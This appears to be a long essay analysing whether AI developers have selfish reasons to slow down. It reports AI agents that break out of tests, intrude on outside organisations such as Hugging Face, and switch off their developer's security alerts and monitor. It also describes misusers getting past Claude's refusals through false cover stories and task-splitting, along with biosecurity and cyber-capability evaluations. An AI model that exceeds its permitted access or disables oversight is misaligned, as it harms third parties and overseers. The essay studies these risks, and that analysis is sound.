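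Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma, another name for the coordination game. In their invented example, two states that hold back get 10 each, and two that build get 1 each. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0 (reading their table so that it fits their description of the game). With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back unless it thinks the rival is more than about 89% likely to build. The game has the same structure as their example with the 10% risk, but holding back remains the better choice at a much higher chance that the rival will build. They say their analysis would hold even if states only mildly preferred mutual restraint. The same outcomes would be stable, but inspectors would have to do much more to assure each state that the other is holding back.

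A Chinese system that nobody controlled would threaten the United States whether or not the United States had built one too, so loss of control is not own harm in these calculations. Tegmark expects restraint without a treaty because he thinks the same reasoning will stop both governments, leaving each with little to fear from the other. If one government dismissed the danger, the other would still be exposed to it even if it held back.

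Goldstein, who writes for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, starts from a similar premise, but his conclusion relies less on unilateral restraint. He writes that none of the leading companies wants to be responsible for a disaster, and neither does Washington or Beijing. But he thinks that the companies will have to form a coalition with common rules, and that the two states may need a new kind of arms control.

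His phrase about responsibility points to blame, which would harm the developer itself, because blame falls on whoever caused a disaster and not on bystanders who suffered from it. Fear of blame could therefore restrain a developer even when the physical damage would fall on others, but only if courts, voters and customers could still hold it responsible after the disaster. They could not do so if humans had permanently lost control.

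### Who bears the harm at each scale

Sabotage or deception inside the developer's company is own harm. A company that had not built the two coding agents of October 2026 would not have lost its monitoring to them, whatever its rivals' agents were doing. An agent could do more serious harm by falsifying research results or hiding a flaw in the next model. The developer could avoid all of these harms by holding back, so they belong in the own cost *o*.

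However, harm inside the company may spread outside it. A developer whose monitoring is off will be slower to notice when an agent attacks somebody else.

When a system acts without authority against outsiders, most of the harm falls on them rather than on the developer. Hugging Face bore most of the harm from the July break-in, while OpenAI's share was limited to repairs, delays and legal claims.

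A lasting loss of human control would harm both the developer and its rivals. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent human disempowerment as the loss of people's meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and of every realistic way to regain it. People might stay alive and even prosperous. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish this from extinction and from an irreversible collapse of civilisation, which would also harm both the developer and its rivals.

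They also describe a gradual route to disempowerment, in which institutions hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. No single system has to escape for this to happen. A developer that withdrew would remove only its own contribution, which might be small if many others were supplying similar systems.

| What happens | Who bears most of the harm | What the developer avoids by holding back alone |
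|---|---|---|
| **Sabotage or deception inside the company** | The developer | All of it |
| **Unauthorised action against outsiders** | Third parties or rivals | Only the costs that come back to it |
| **Lasting loss of human control** | Everyone | Only the danger that its own system would add |

The first two kinds can occur together, as they did in July. The developer's incentives depend on how much of the total harm falls in each row.

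### Who suffered in 2026

The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) covers most of the cases that companies and governments disclosed between July and late October. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* and Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* give more detail on the damage in two of them. Anthropic, Meta and Google compete with OpenAI, and PyPI is a public library of software written in Python.

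| Incident | Developer | Who was harmed | How badly | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face**, July | OpenAI | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and OpenAI | Agents copied private code, obtained credentials and caused an outage at OpenAI | OpenAI |
| **Medicare statistics portal**, 18 June | OpenAI | The Australian government | An agent entered a portal that held aggregate health data but no personal information | Associated Press |
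| **Three break-ins**, disclosed 30 July | Anthropic | Three organisations and the owners of 15 systems | A malicious package on PyPI ran on 15 systems, and the model entered a security vendor's infrastructure | Associated Press, SC Media |
| **Break-in during a security test**, disclosed in August | Meta | An unnamed company | The model changed the company's internal systems in ways that Meta has not explained | Tom's Guide |
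| **Three break-ins**, May | Google | Three companies | The model got in with guessed or exposed passwords | Associated Press |
| **American government websites**, disclosed 25 September | OpenAI | The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau | Agents read public information, and OpenAI found no sign of a compromise | Associated Press |
| **Library and Archives Canada**, 28 May and 9 June | Unconfirmed, possibly OpenAI | The Canadian government | Simple hacking attempts apparently failed | Associated Press |
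| **False tip about a murder**, 18 July | Anthropic | Philadelphia police | The tip ended up as spam and never reached the police | Associated Press |
| **UK AI Security Institute test**, summer | Anthropic | A software maintainer on GitHub | The model used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve malware | Associated Press |
| **Disabled monitoring**, 3 and 6 October | OpenAI | OpenAI | Agents switched off security alerts and removed a monitor | tv3.lt |

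Only outsiders were affected in eight of these ten entries. Both OpenAI and outsiders were affected in July, and only the developer was affected in October. The number of outsiders affected is much larger than the table suggests. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations its agents may have affected. Some agents had edited public wiki pages to use them as message boards, and the pages had to be cleaned up.

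Another case follows the same pattern, although no frontier developer was running the test. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes an intrusion at WorkOS, an American technology company. A security researcher was testing an AI hacking tool called ARTEX when it left its test environment and downloaded names, contact details, and sales and support messages belonging to WorkOS's customers. The intrusion began on 25 October, and WorkOS noticed it five days later. The researcher came forward, said it was an accident, and reported deleting the data. The intrusion harmed WorkOS and its customers far more than the person running the tool.

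So far the damage has been modest. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests, and no other customer content. Several of the attempts on government websites failed. Even in the worst cases, the victims mainly lost secrets and had to investigate and repair their systems.

Companies have named few of the firms their models broke into, so we can't tell how many were competitors. The known victims are mostly governments and businesses outside the race to build the strongest AI. This makes self-restraint less likely, because harm to bystanders gives developers no selfish reason to want an agreement to stop, even one that also binds their rivals.

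### Why the next victims may be different

The public record probably understates how often developers harm themselves. An outside victim can notice an attack and announce it, as Hugging Face did, but the public learns of sabotage inside a company only if the company reports it. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, though it had made only 27 public. As far as the public knows, most of these were not successful attacks. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Until they publish more, the share of victims who are outsiders is uncertain.

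The tests also made harm to outsiders more likely. In the Hugging Face, Meta and Google cases, and in the three that Anthropic disclosed in July, the developers had given their models hacking exercises. Anthropic's models had to break into another machine on a network and find a hidden piece of information. A model that is given that task and unexpectedly has access to the internet is likely to attack a stranger's computer. A model that managed its developer's data centres would have more opportunity to damage those.

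The agents at OpenAI chose their targets by what they needed for the task. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed on their message board during the attack. When agents got stuck on them, they looked for answers wherever they might exist. One agent noted in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, but weighed this against reaching a solution. If the useful information had been on OpenAI's payroll server, the agents might well have gone there for the same reason.

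A severe loss of control might differ fundamentally from the incidents so far, which ended because somebody at the company stopped the run or the test finished. A system that could keep people from stopping it would probably have to disable its developer's controls first, which would make the developer an early target. If the system were powerful enough to fit Katzke and Futerman's argument, the developer's own state would be in as much danger as any other. Even a long record of weak systems harming outsiders would not rule out great danger to the developers of strong ones.

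The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to examine whether the agents would have behaved even more severely under different circumstances, and whether particular training runs taught them to behave as they did. If training to win by any means produced the July attack, more capable models trained the same way could act against their developer with the same persistence. If the cause was peculiar to one badly secured test, the attack is weak evidence about larger risks.

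OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot". That fairly describes what its agents were able to do, but it doesn't establish who would be harmed next time. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step from a local failure to a global catastrophe needs its own evidence, including the spread of the damage and the failure of every attempt to stop it. The attack is evidence about the early steps, but it doesn't show that a permanent loss of control is coming or that the next failure would harm the developer as little as this one harmed OpenAI.

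Self-interest would best restrain a developer acting alone if the danger were of intermediate size, such as a system that destroyed its developer's models and data centres and then stopped. That loss would outweigh even a large prize, and the developer could avoid it entirely by not building the system. None of the disclosed cases comes close. The harms that developers brought on themselves in 2026 were outages, lost monitoring and weeks of repair, which are small next to what they expect to gain by winning. Harms large enough to outweigh that gain would come from systems that threaten everyone, whoever builds them.

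## Misuse and the people it reaches

A misused AI system does what its user wants, so whom it harms depends largely on who is using it. Misuse mainly threatens adversaries only if the user is on the developer's side, as when the developer's own state uses the system to hack a foreign rival's army. But criminals, terrorists or foreign states may also get hold of the system, and people in the developer's own country may use it against their fellow citizens. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts states, companies and individuals as possible misusers.

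### An American model in foreign hands

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that someone was using its model Claude to break into computer networks. That November it described the operation in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

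Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators lied to it, claiming to work for cybersecurity firms and to be running defensive tests. Their software also split each attack into small jobs that each looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

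This account is hard to check from outside. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that other investigators could use to test the attribution to China or the 80–90% figure. It called the operation the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", but people had to authorise each escalation and check the results, because Claude often exaggerated and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work. Even if Anthropic overstated Claude's independence, the case is evidence that outsiders can misuse an American company's product.

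Later cases involve a wider range of users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including these:

| User, in Anthropic's judgement | What the user did with Claude | Target |
|---|---|---|
| **Russian espionage group** | Broke into networks and stole email | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe |
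| **Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters gang** | Stole data and demanded ransoms | Companies, including an airline with tens of millions of passenger records |
| **Chinese defence researcher** | Built software that ranks radars and air defences for attack | 12 sites in Taiwan, in simulation |
| **Freelance engineers with Russian ties** | Built software for drones that could pick and strike human targets unaided | Ukrainian front-line areas, in planning |
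| **Chinese app studio** | Ran thousands of fake dating profiles | At least 25,000 people, with American users as the intended market |

The Taiwan case is nearly the reverse of the usual claim. Anthropic links the researcher to institutions that include the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences. The software modelled the American air defence systems Patriot and THAAD, so someone was using an American AI model to plan how to defeat American weapons.

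Anthropic says it picked its most notable cases, and it mostly sees misuse of its own products, so the table is weak evidence of how common each kind of misuse is. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that technical skill no longer separates high-risk users from low-risk ones. Other companies' products are misused too. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research on Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, whose fighters used four American AI tools and the Chinese DeepSeek, in part to design explosive devices.

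Nearly all the harm from misuse falls on people outside the company that built the model. The company itself faces the cost of investigations, some embarrassment and whatever liability the courts impose. Its home country is more exposed, because the country's citizens and armed forces may be among the targets.

### Copying a model without its safeguards

Anthropic can't stop a thief who has copied its model's weights by banning an account. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want states to keep the weights of the most advanced systems away from terrorists and small hostile states. They consider patching known software flaws the easy part. Guarding against a company's own staff is harder, and strict security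 slows everyone's work. Some developers also publish their weights, so anyone can download them without having to steal them.

A competitor can get some of the same benefit by distillation, training one model to imitate another's answers. Anthropic says people working for the Chinese technology company Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this to Claude, and it counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. In Anthropic's own experiments, distillation helped a model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. Claude's safeguards against misuse did not carry over to the copy. Anthropic made these attributions itself and competes with the companies it accuses, so its figures need independent confirmation.

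Copying also weakens the incentive to race. As in the RAND model, winning is worth less when the loser can easily adopt the technology, so a developer that can't protect its model gains less from hurrying. That developer also arms whoever copies the model. Good security reduces the danger from thieves but makes winning more valuable, so a state that secures its models might race harder.

### Why an epidemic does not stay with the enemy

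An epidemic aimed at a rival is close to a shared harm, because travellers and soldiers would carry the disease across borders and the attacker could not recall it. Grey and Segerie put the deaths from the 1918 influenza pandemic at 50 to 100 million. An attacker might try to vaccinate its own people first, but it would have to do so without alerting the enemy, and the disease might change enough as it spread to make the vaccine ineffective.

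Poisons are easier to contain, because they harm only the people exposed to them. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. But the cult was attacking its own compatriots, which shows that a terrorist's target can have little to do with rivalry between states.

A state that wants its population to survive has strong reason not to start an epidemic, but a cult that welcomes mass death has no such reason, and an ordinary laboratory could start one by accident. The danger from AI depends heavily on whether it lets small groups do work that used to require trained scientists.

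By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). But answering questions is easier than working in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the advantage would carry over to laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous questions switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample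 came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The other results were more favourable to AI. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The team pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

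The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Almost everybody had expected more people to finish. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the trial. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were that 27% would finish with AI and 12% without it.

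Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, could work only in supervised sessions, and used models that are now more than a year old. But they didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made their work easier than a real attacker's.

No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. The closest is a reanalysis of the earlier trial. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. Many people had attributed the lack of uplift to novices' lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from doing laboratory work. A better model can't supply that skill, but it can stop giving bad advice, and Rodriguez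 and colleagues show that the advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, add that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also took part in the reanalysis.

AI models already help novices a great deal with computer-based biology work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Nearly 90% of the participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. Experts may gain too. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents let specialists test far more designs than before and open specialised biological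 tools to people who could not previously use them.

Anthropic says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were well below the point where they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It says the evidence for its 2026 models is no longer certain, so it cannot give the same assurance. It has therefore restricted a wide range of biological questions on its newer models. This is not a finding that the models can help build a weapon, but Anthropic, which is closest to the evidence, no longer rules that out.

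### When the victims are compatriots

The people who control a powerful AI system could also use it against their own country. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group, such as a company's executives or a president and a few officers, would use AI to seize power or hold on to it illegally. The victims would be the developer's fellow citizens, who would be worse off the better the system worked.

A dictator needs soldiers to occupy the streets, officials to run the ministries and analysts to watch the opposition. Any of them may refuse, leak the plan or change sides, and that has sometimes stopped a coup when the law could not. If AI systems did this work and obeyed only the people at the top, those people would need far fewer helpers. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-driven surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable.

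Anthropic's September report contains evidence for one step of this argument, that AI can replace staff. A Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups once employed many teams of analysts. It is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. In Mali, one consultant working for the security authorities used Claude to design a system to intercept communications on every mobile network in the country.

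These cases differ greatly from a coup, because the governments already held power and their citizens were strangers to the American company whose model the governments used. But the cases do show that a model's refusals can be easy to get around. Claude declined to write a report on suppressing unrest for a user linked to Chinese public security, but the user rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". An insider at the developer might not even need to rephrase, because they may be able to remove the safeguards.

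For the country as a whole, a coup of this kind is own harm, because Americans would be exposed to an American company's executives whether China raced or held back. Rule by a foreign dictatorship may be worse, as an advocate of racing could reply, but winning the race would leave citizens just as exposed to a coup by the winners on their own side.

The people who set the pace may be the ones who hope to benefit from misuse. The harm would fall on others, and the prospect of power gives them a reason to hurry. Self-interest therefore supports restraint only if the people who would suffer have a say. Those people might do better to demand divided control than a slower pace. For example, a company could require several people to approve any change to a model's safeguards and let outside inspectors look for hidden instructions. A slower pace would help if such checks took longer to set up than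 the next model took to build. Racing undermines divided control because it encourages secrecy, which leaves fewer people who know what a system can do and could object.

### Limiting access or building more slowly

Misuse by outsiders gives a developer a reason to control who uses its system, which is a smaller sacrifice than not building it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already vet users before giving them access to some advanced capabilities. Anthropic thinks this is the only safe way to offer its strongest biological capabilities, because filtering technical questions can't reliably separate people who want a medicine from people who want a weapon.

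Such limits do some good. One researcher in a region that Anthropic does not serve spent weeks using Claude to plan risky experiments on bird flu. Filters on the company's stronger models limited the researcher to its weakest ones, which Anthropic judges gave mostly clerical help.

But a determined user can go elsewhere. In May 2026 Anthropic blocked a request for help with research, planned for a military institute, that could have made a virus more dangerous. The request came through a platform that served dozens of biologists in countries where Claude is unavailable. The platform's developers had already built a way to send a competitor's model the questions that Claude refused. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. Still, a user who did could follow the same route, and one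 company's refusal would not protect the public if another sufficiently capable model answered.

Some developers of specialised biological AI tools publish only part of how the tools work, to make misuse harder, but this secrecy may not last either. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test of whether general AI agents can reconstruct such tools from limited public information. If they can, withholding a tool would protect the public for only a short time. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* cites a RAND warning that no single safeguard can stop people from trying to develop weapons with AI, so states also need to screen orders for dangerous materials and prepare a response.

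Hendrycks and colleagues favour such controls over slowing down, and say voluntary pauses by companies cannot change the contest between states. They propose tracking advanced AI chips, protecting model weights and encouraging companies to block malicious use. Every state has an interest in keeping such capabilities from terrorists, so rivals could cooperate on these measures even while they race.

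A slower pace has one advantage over all of these controls, because nobody can steal or trick a model that does not exist. It also gives defenders time. In October 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines faster. According to the announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the government will contribute £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, largely in computing and access to their models. Vaccines would help no matter which country's model an attacker had used. But the lab depends on the same frontier models that create some of the danger, so slowing their development could slow the defence too.

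The main objection to slowing down alone is that misuse of foreign models can also harm a state. If an attacker can choose between an American model and an equally capable Chinese one, America gains little by withholding its own, because it loses the model's benefits and the attacker uses the Chinese one. In the earlier mathematical model, *m* is close to zero here, because a second available system adds little to the danger from the first.

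The objection is strongest against a developer that is level with its rivals or behind them, because a leader can withhold something that nobody else has yet. Suppose a company is eight months ahead and about to finish the first model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If it stops, attackers go without that help for up to eight months. If it goes ahead and somebody steals the weights, attackers have the help at once.

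The developer's pause could last longer than eight months if its rivals had been catching up by copying its models. Anthropic says that Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers trained their models on Claude's answers, and they couldn't copy a model that Anthropic never released. If they could make the same progress on their own, the pause could last eight months at most.

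## Cyber offence and military use against a rival

Cyber offence and military use are the clearest cases of external harm, because a state that builds a better weapon intends to use it against someone else. The damage these uses can do is part of why states want them. In the earlier model of two racing countries, neither country counts harm to its rival as a reason not to accelerate, and a military advantage makes winning worth more.

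Stuxnet shows how one-sided the harm from a cyberattack can be. The computer worm, which most investigators attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010. It also infected tens of thousands of other computers but did them almost no damage, because its designers had written it to act only on machinery set up like the plant's.

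AI could give a state much larger advantages. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, which would let the state that owned it subdue adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence. They also imagine AI that finds every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher, which could disarm a nuclear power. If the advantage of getting such a capability before a rival (the first-mover advantage) is large, every state has a reason to hurry.

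The only selfish reason for restraint would be blowback, the harm a weapon or tool aimed at others does to its user. Weapons have hurt their users by malfunctioning, spreading beyond the target and provoking the enemy.

### What AI can do to a network

AISI measures cyber capability partly by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so the tasks were too easy to measure the limit of its ability.

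AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to attack in many steps. Before April 2026 no publicly released model had finished the one called The Last Ones. These are the best results since then:

| Range | Set-up | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| **The Last Ones** | 32 steps through a small, weakly defended network | Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| **Cooling Tower** | A second small, undefended network | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
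| **Zero Energy** | Stronger security and no planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra all 11 that ran to the end, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The models started without a login and had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password, which an attacker can reuse. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

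The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and the range lacked a Windows feature that protects stored passwords. A router error also let the models reach protected internal services from the start. Mathur points out in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that breaking into an organisation is different from starting inside it.

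AISI nevertheless calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Larger budgets or human guidance might improve them. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he adds that the test is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

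OpenAI's safety rules set a threshold for cyber capability called Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had this ability. It now rates both Astra models as Critical, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report.

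Outside testers also found a large but uneven improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against current commercial software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 15% to 30% on medium ones.

For a state that already employs skilled hackers, AI may mainly make attacks cheaper. Attacks that take experts days or weeks might soon cost a few hundred dollars each, so the state could attack many more targets at once. Its enemies could do the same once they had a similar model. None of this shows that AI can defeat a well-defended military network.

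### Superiority and security

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, foresaw this problem in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. He accepted the military's reasons for wanting better technology than any adversary, but argued that superiority is not the same as security.

Danzig expected the pursuit of military superiority to increase the risk of losing control of new technologies. He reasoned that superior weapons deter attacks because an enemy who fears the response may decide not to attack, but that this doesn't prevent accidents, since nobody decides to have one. Complex and opaque new technologies will produce accidents, unexpected effects and opportunities for sabotage, so the military will sometimes lose control of what it creates. Other countries will soon copy the technology and will probably spend less on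 safety. Every advance therefore puts more dangerous machinery into the world, much of it held by less careful countries.

He had made a similar argument about computer networks in an earlier report, summarised in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Report Warns of Inherent Risks in Cyber Technology*. He warned that concentrating data makes an organisation more efficient but lets a successful intruder steal or corrupt far more of it.

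Danzig wanted the United States to design systems that fail safely, plan for accidents, and help its opponents control their own technology, since a pathogen or computer virus they released by mistake could harm Americans too. He did not ask the country to stop building these systems. He had little confidence in keeping a human "in the loop", which means requiring a person to approve what a machine does.

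Events since 2018 have supported much of this. In 2026 AI agents accidentally broke into outside organisations while their developers were testing them, although the developers were companies rather than armies. The Astra models worked for many hours without human help, and requiring a person to approve each step would have made them much slower. Several governments have promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. A weaker state that was falling behind might want automatic launch, and the Soviet Union built a system of that kind.

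The pursuit of superiority has continued. The Stimson Center, another American think tank, criticises a proposed strategy called Offset-X, which would use new technologies in ways that China would struggle to copy quickly. It says the strategy is based on the mistaken assumption that technological superiority is decisive and attainable.

Danzig's argument has had little effect, partly because, as he says, nobody can reliably estimate the risks he describes. An official weighing a visible military advantage against an accident of unknown probability will often choose the advantage. Past accidents give some idea of the harm that such an accident could cause.

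### Weapons that harm their own side

The British army made its first gas attack on 25 September 1915, near Loos in northern France. It released about 140 tons of chlorine and relied on the wind to carry it to the German trenches. On parts of the front the wind was too weak or blew the wrong way, and the gas drifted over British soldiers. About 2,600 of them suffered from gas, and seven died.

The British responded by improving the weapon. For the rest of the war, the army increasingly used shells and mortar bombs that released gas over the enemy, so it depended less on the wind.

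Modern weapons can also mistake friends for enemies. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. In both cases the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The United States and its allies kept using Patriots because an army under missile attack wants a missile defence, even one that sometimes makes fatal mistakes.

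These deaths are own harm because the British army could have prevented them by not releasing its chlorine, whatever the Germans did with their own gas. But the harm was small compared with the expected advantage, so the builders had a reason to make the weapon more reliable rather than give it up.

How a military buys software affects how often such accidents happen. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that they are more likely if soldiers can report problems only in the last round of testing, when it is too late to change the basic design. One example it gives is an earlier Patriot failure. In 1991, after days of continuous use, a Patriot's clock had drifted so far that the system missed an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Israeli users had noticed the drift two weeks before, and the corrected software arrived the day after the attack.

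A hurried programme leaves less time for such reports. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denies that an AI arms race is under way but warns that belief in one could lead militaries to cut testing and deploy unsafe systems. Own harm of this kind is a reason to slow down, even if it isn't a reason to give up the weapon. A state can slow down without an agreement if the accidents it avoids would harm it more than the delay.

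In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people downwind, including civilians. The Soviet government said the victims had eaten tainted meat. It had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, so it could not admit the cause without exposing its weapons programme.

The harm fell on the Soviet Union itself, because anthrax, unlike an epidemic disease, rarely passes from one person to another. Secrecy protected the programme but made the accident harder to deal with, since residents did not know that they might have inhaled spores. The programme continued for more than a decade after the accident. Such mistakes also happen in open, wealthy countries. FAS's *Egregious safety failures at Army lab led to anthrax mistakes* describes a US Army laboratory that tested defences against germ weapons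 and accidentally shipped live anthrax around the country for over a decade.

An AI cyberweapon could attack systems its user wanted to leave alone. In simulations in September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack corrupts a program that many organisations install. If a military agent did this to reach an enemy's network, it could also infect hospitals and banks at home that used the same program. Limiting the agent to approved targets would reduce the danger, as Stuxnet's narrow design did, but that limit would be harder to guarantee for an agent that chooses its own methods.

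Accidents between two opposing systems could harm both countries. Stock-trading programs sometimes react to one another so quickly that prices collapse within minutes. Foreign Policy (2018) warned that automated weapons could start a "flash war" in the same way, and battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that halt trading. A state could make its own system slower to fire, but it would still be exposed to a rival's system that fires too quickly, so both have a selfish reason to agree on limits.

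### When the weapon spreads

A cyberweapon can leave a working copy of itself on the victim's computer, unlike a shell, which destroys itself when it explodes. Thieves can also copy a cyberweapon before anyone uses it.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a hacking tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool. A month later, attackers used it in WannaCry, a worm that locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the hospital trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. The victims included American companies, whose own government had helped to create the worm by developing EternalBlue.

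In June 2017 Russian military intelligence used the same tool in NotPetya, a worm it hid in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The worm destroyed data across Ukraine and spread through companies that did business there, including the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. It also reached Russia, where the state oil company Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz reported attacks. The White House later put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

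The damage to Russian companies was own harm, because Russia could have avoided it by not releasing the worm. But Ukraine suffered far more, and a more careful design might have kept the worm out of Russia, so blowback of this size gives an attacker reason to target more carefully.

A leaked tool is closer to shared harm because it endangers everyone who uses the vulnerable software, whichever state built the tool. If the United States had never made EternalBlue, it would have avoided this leak but would still have been exposed to leaks from other countries' arsenals. Each new arsenal adds some danger, so *m* in the earlier model is above zero.

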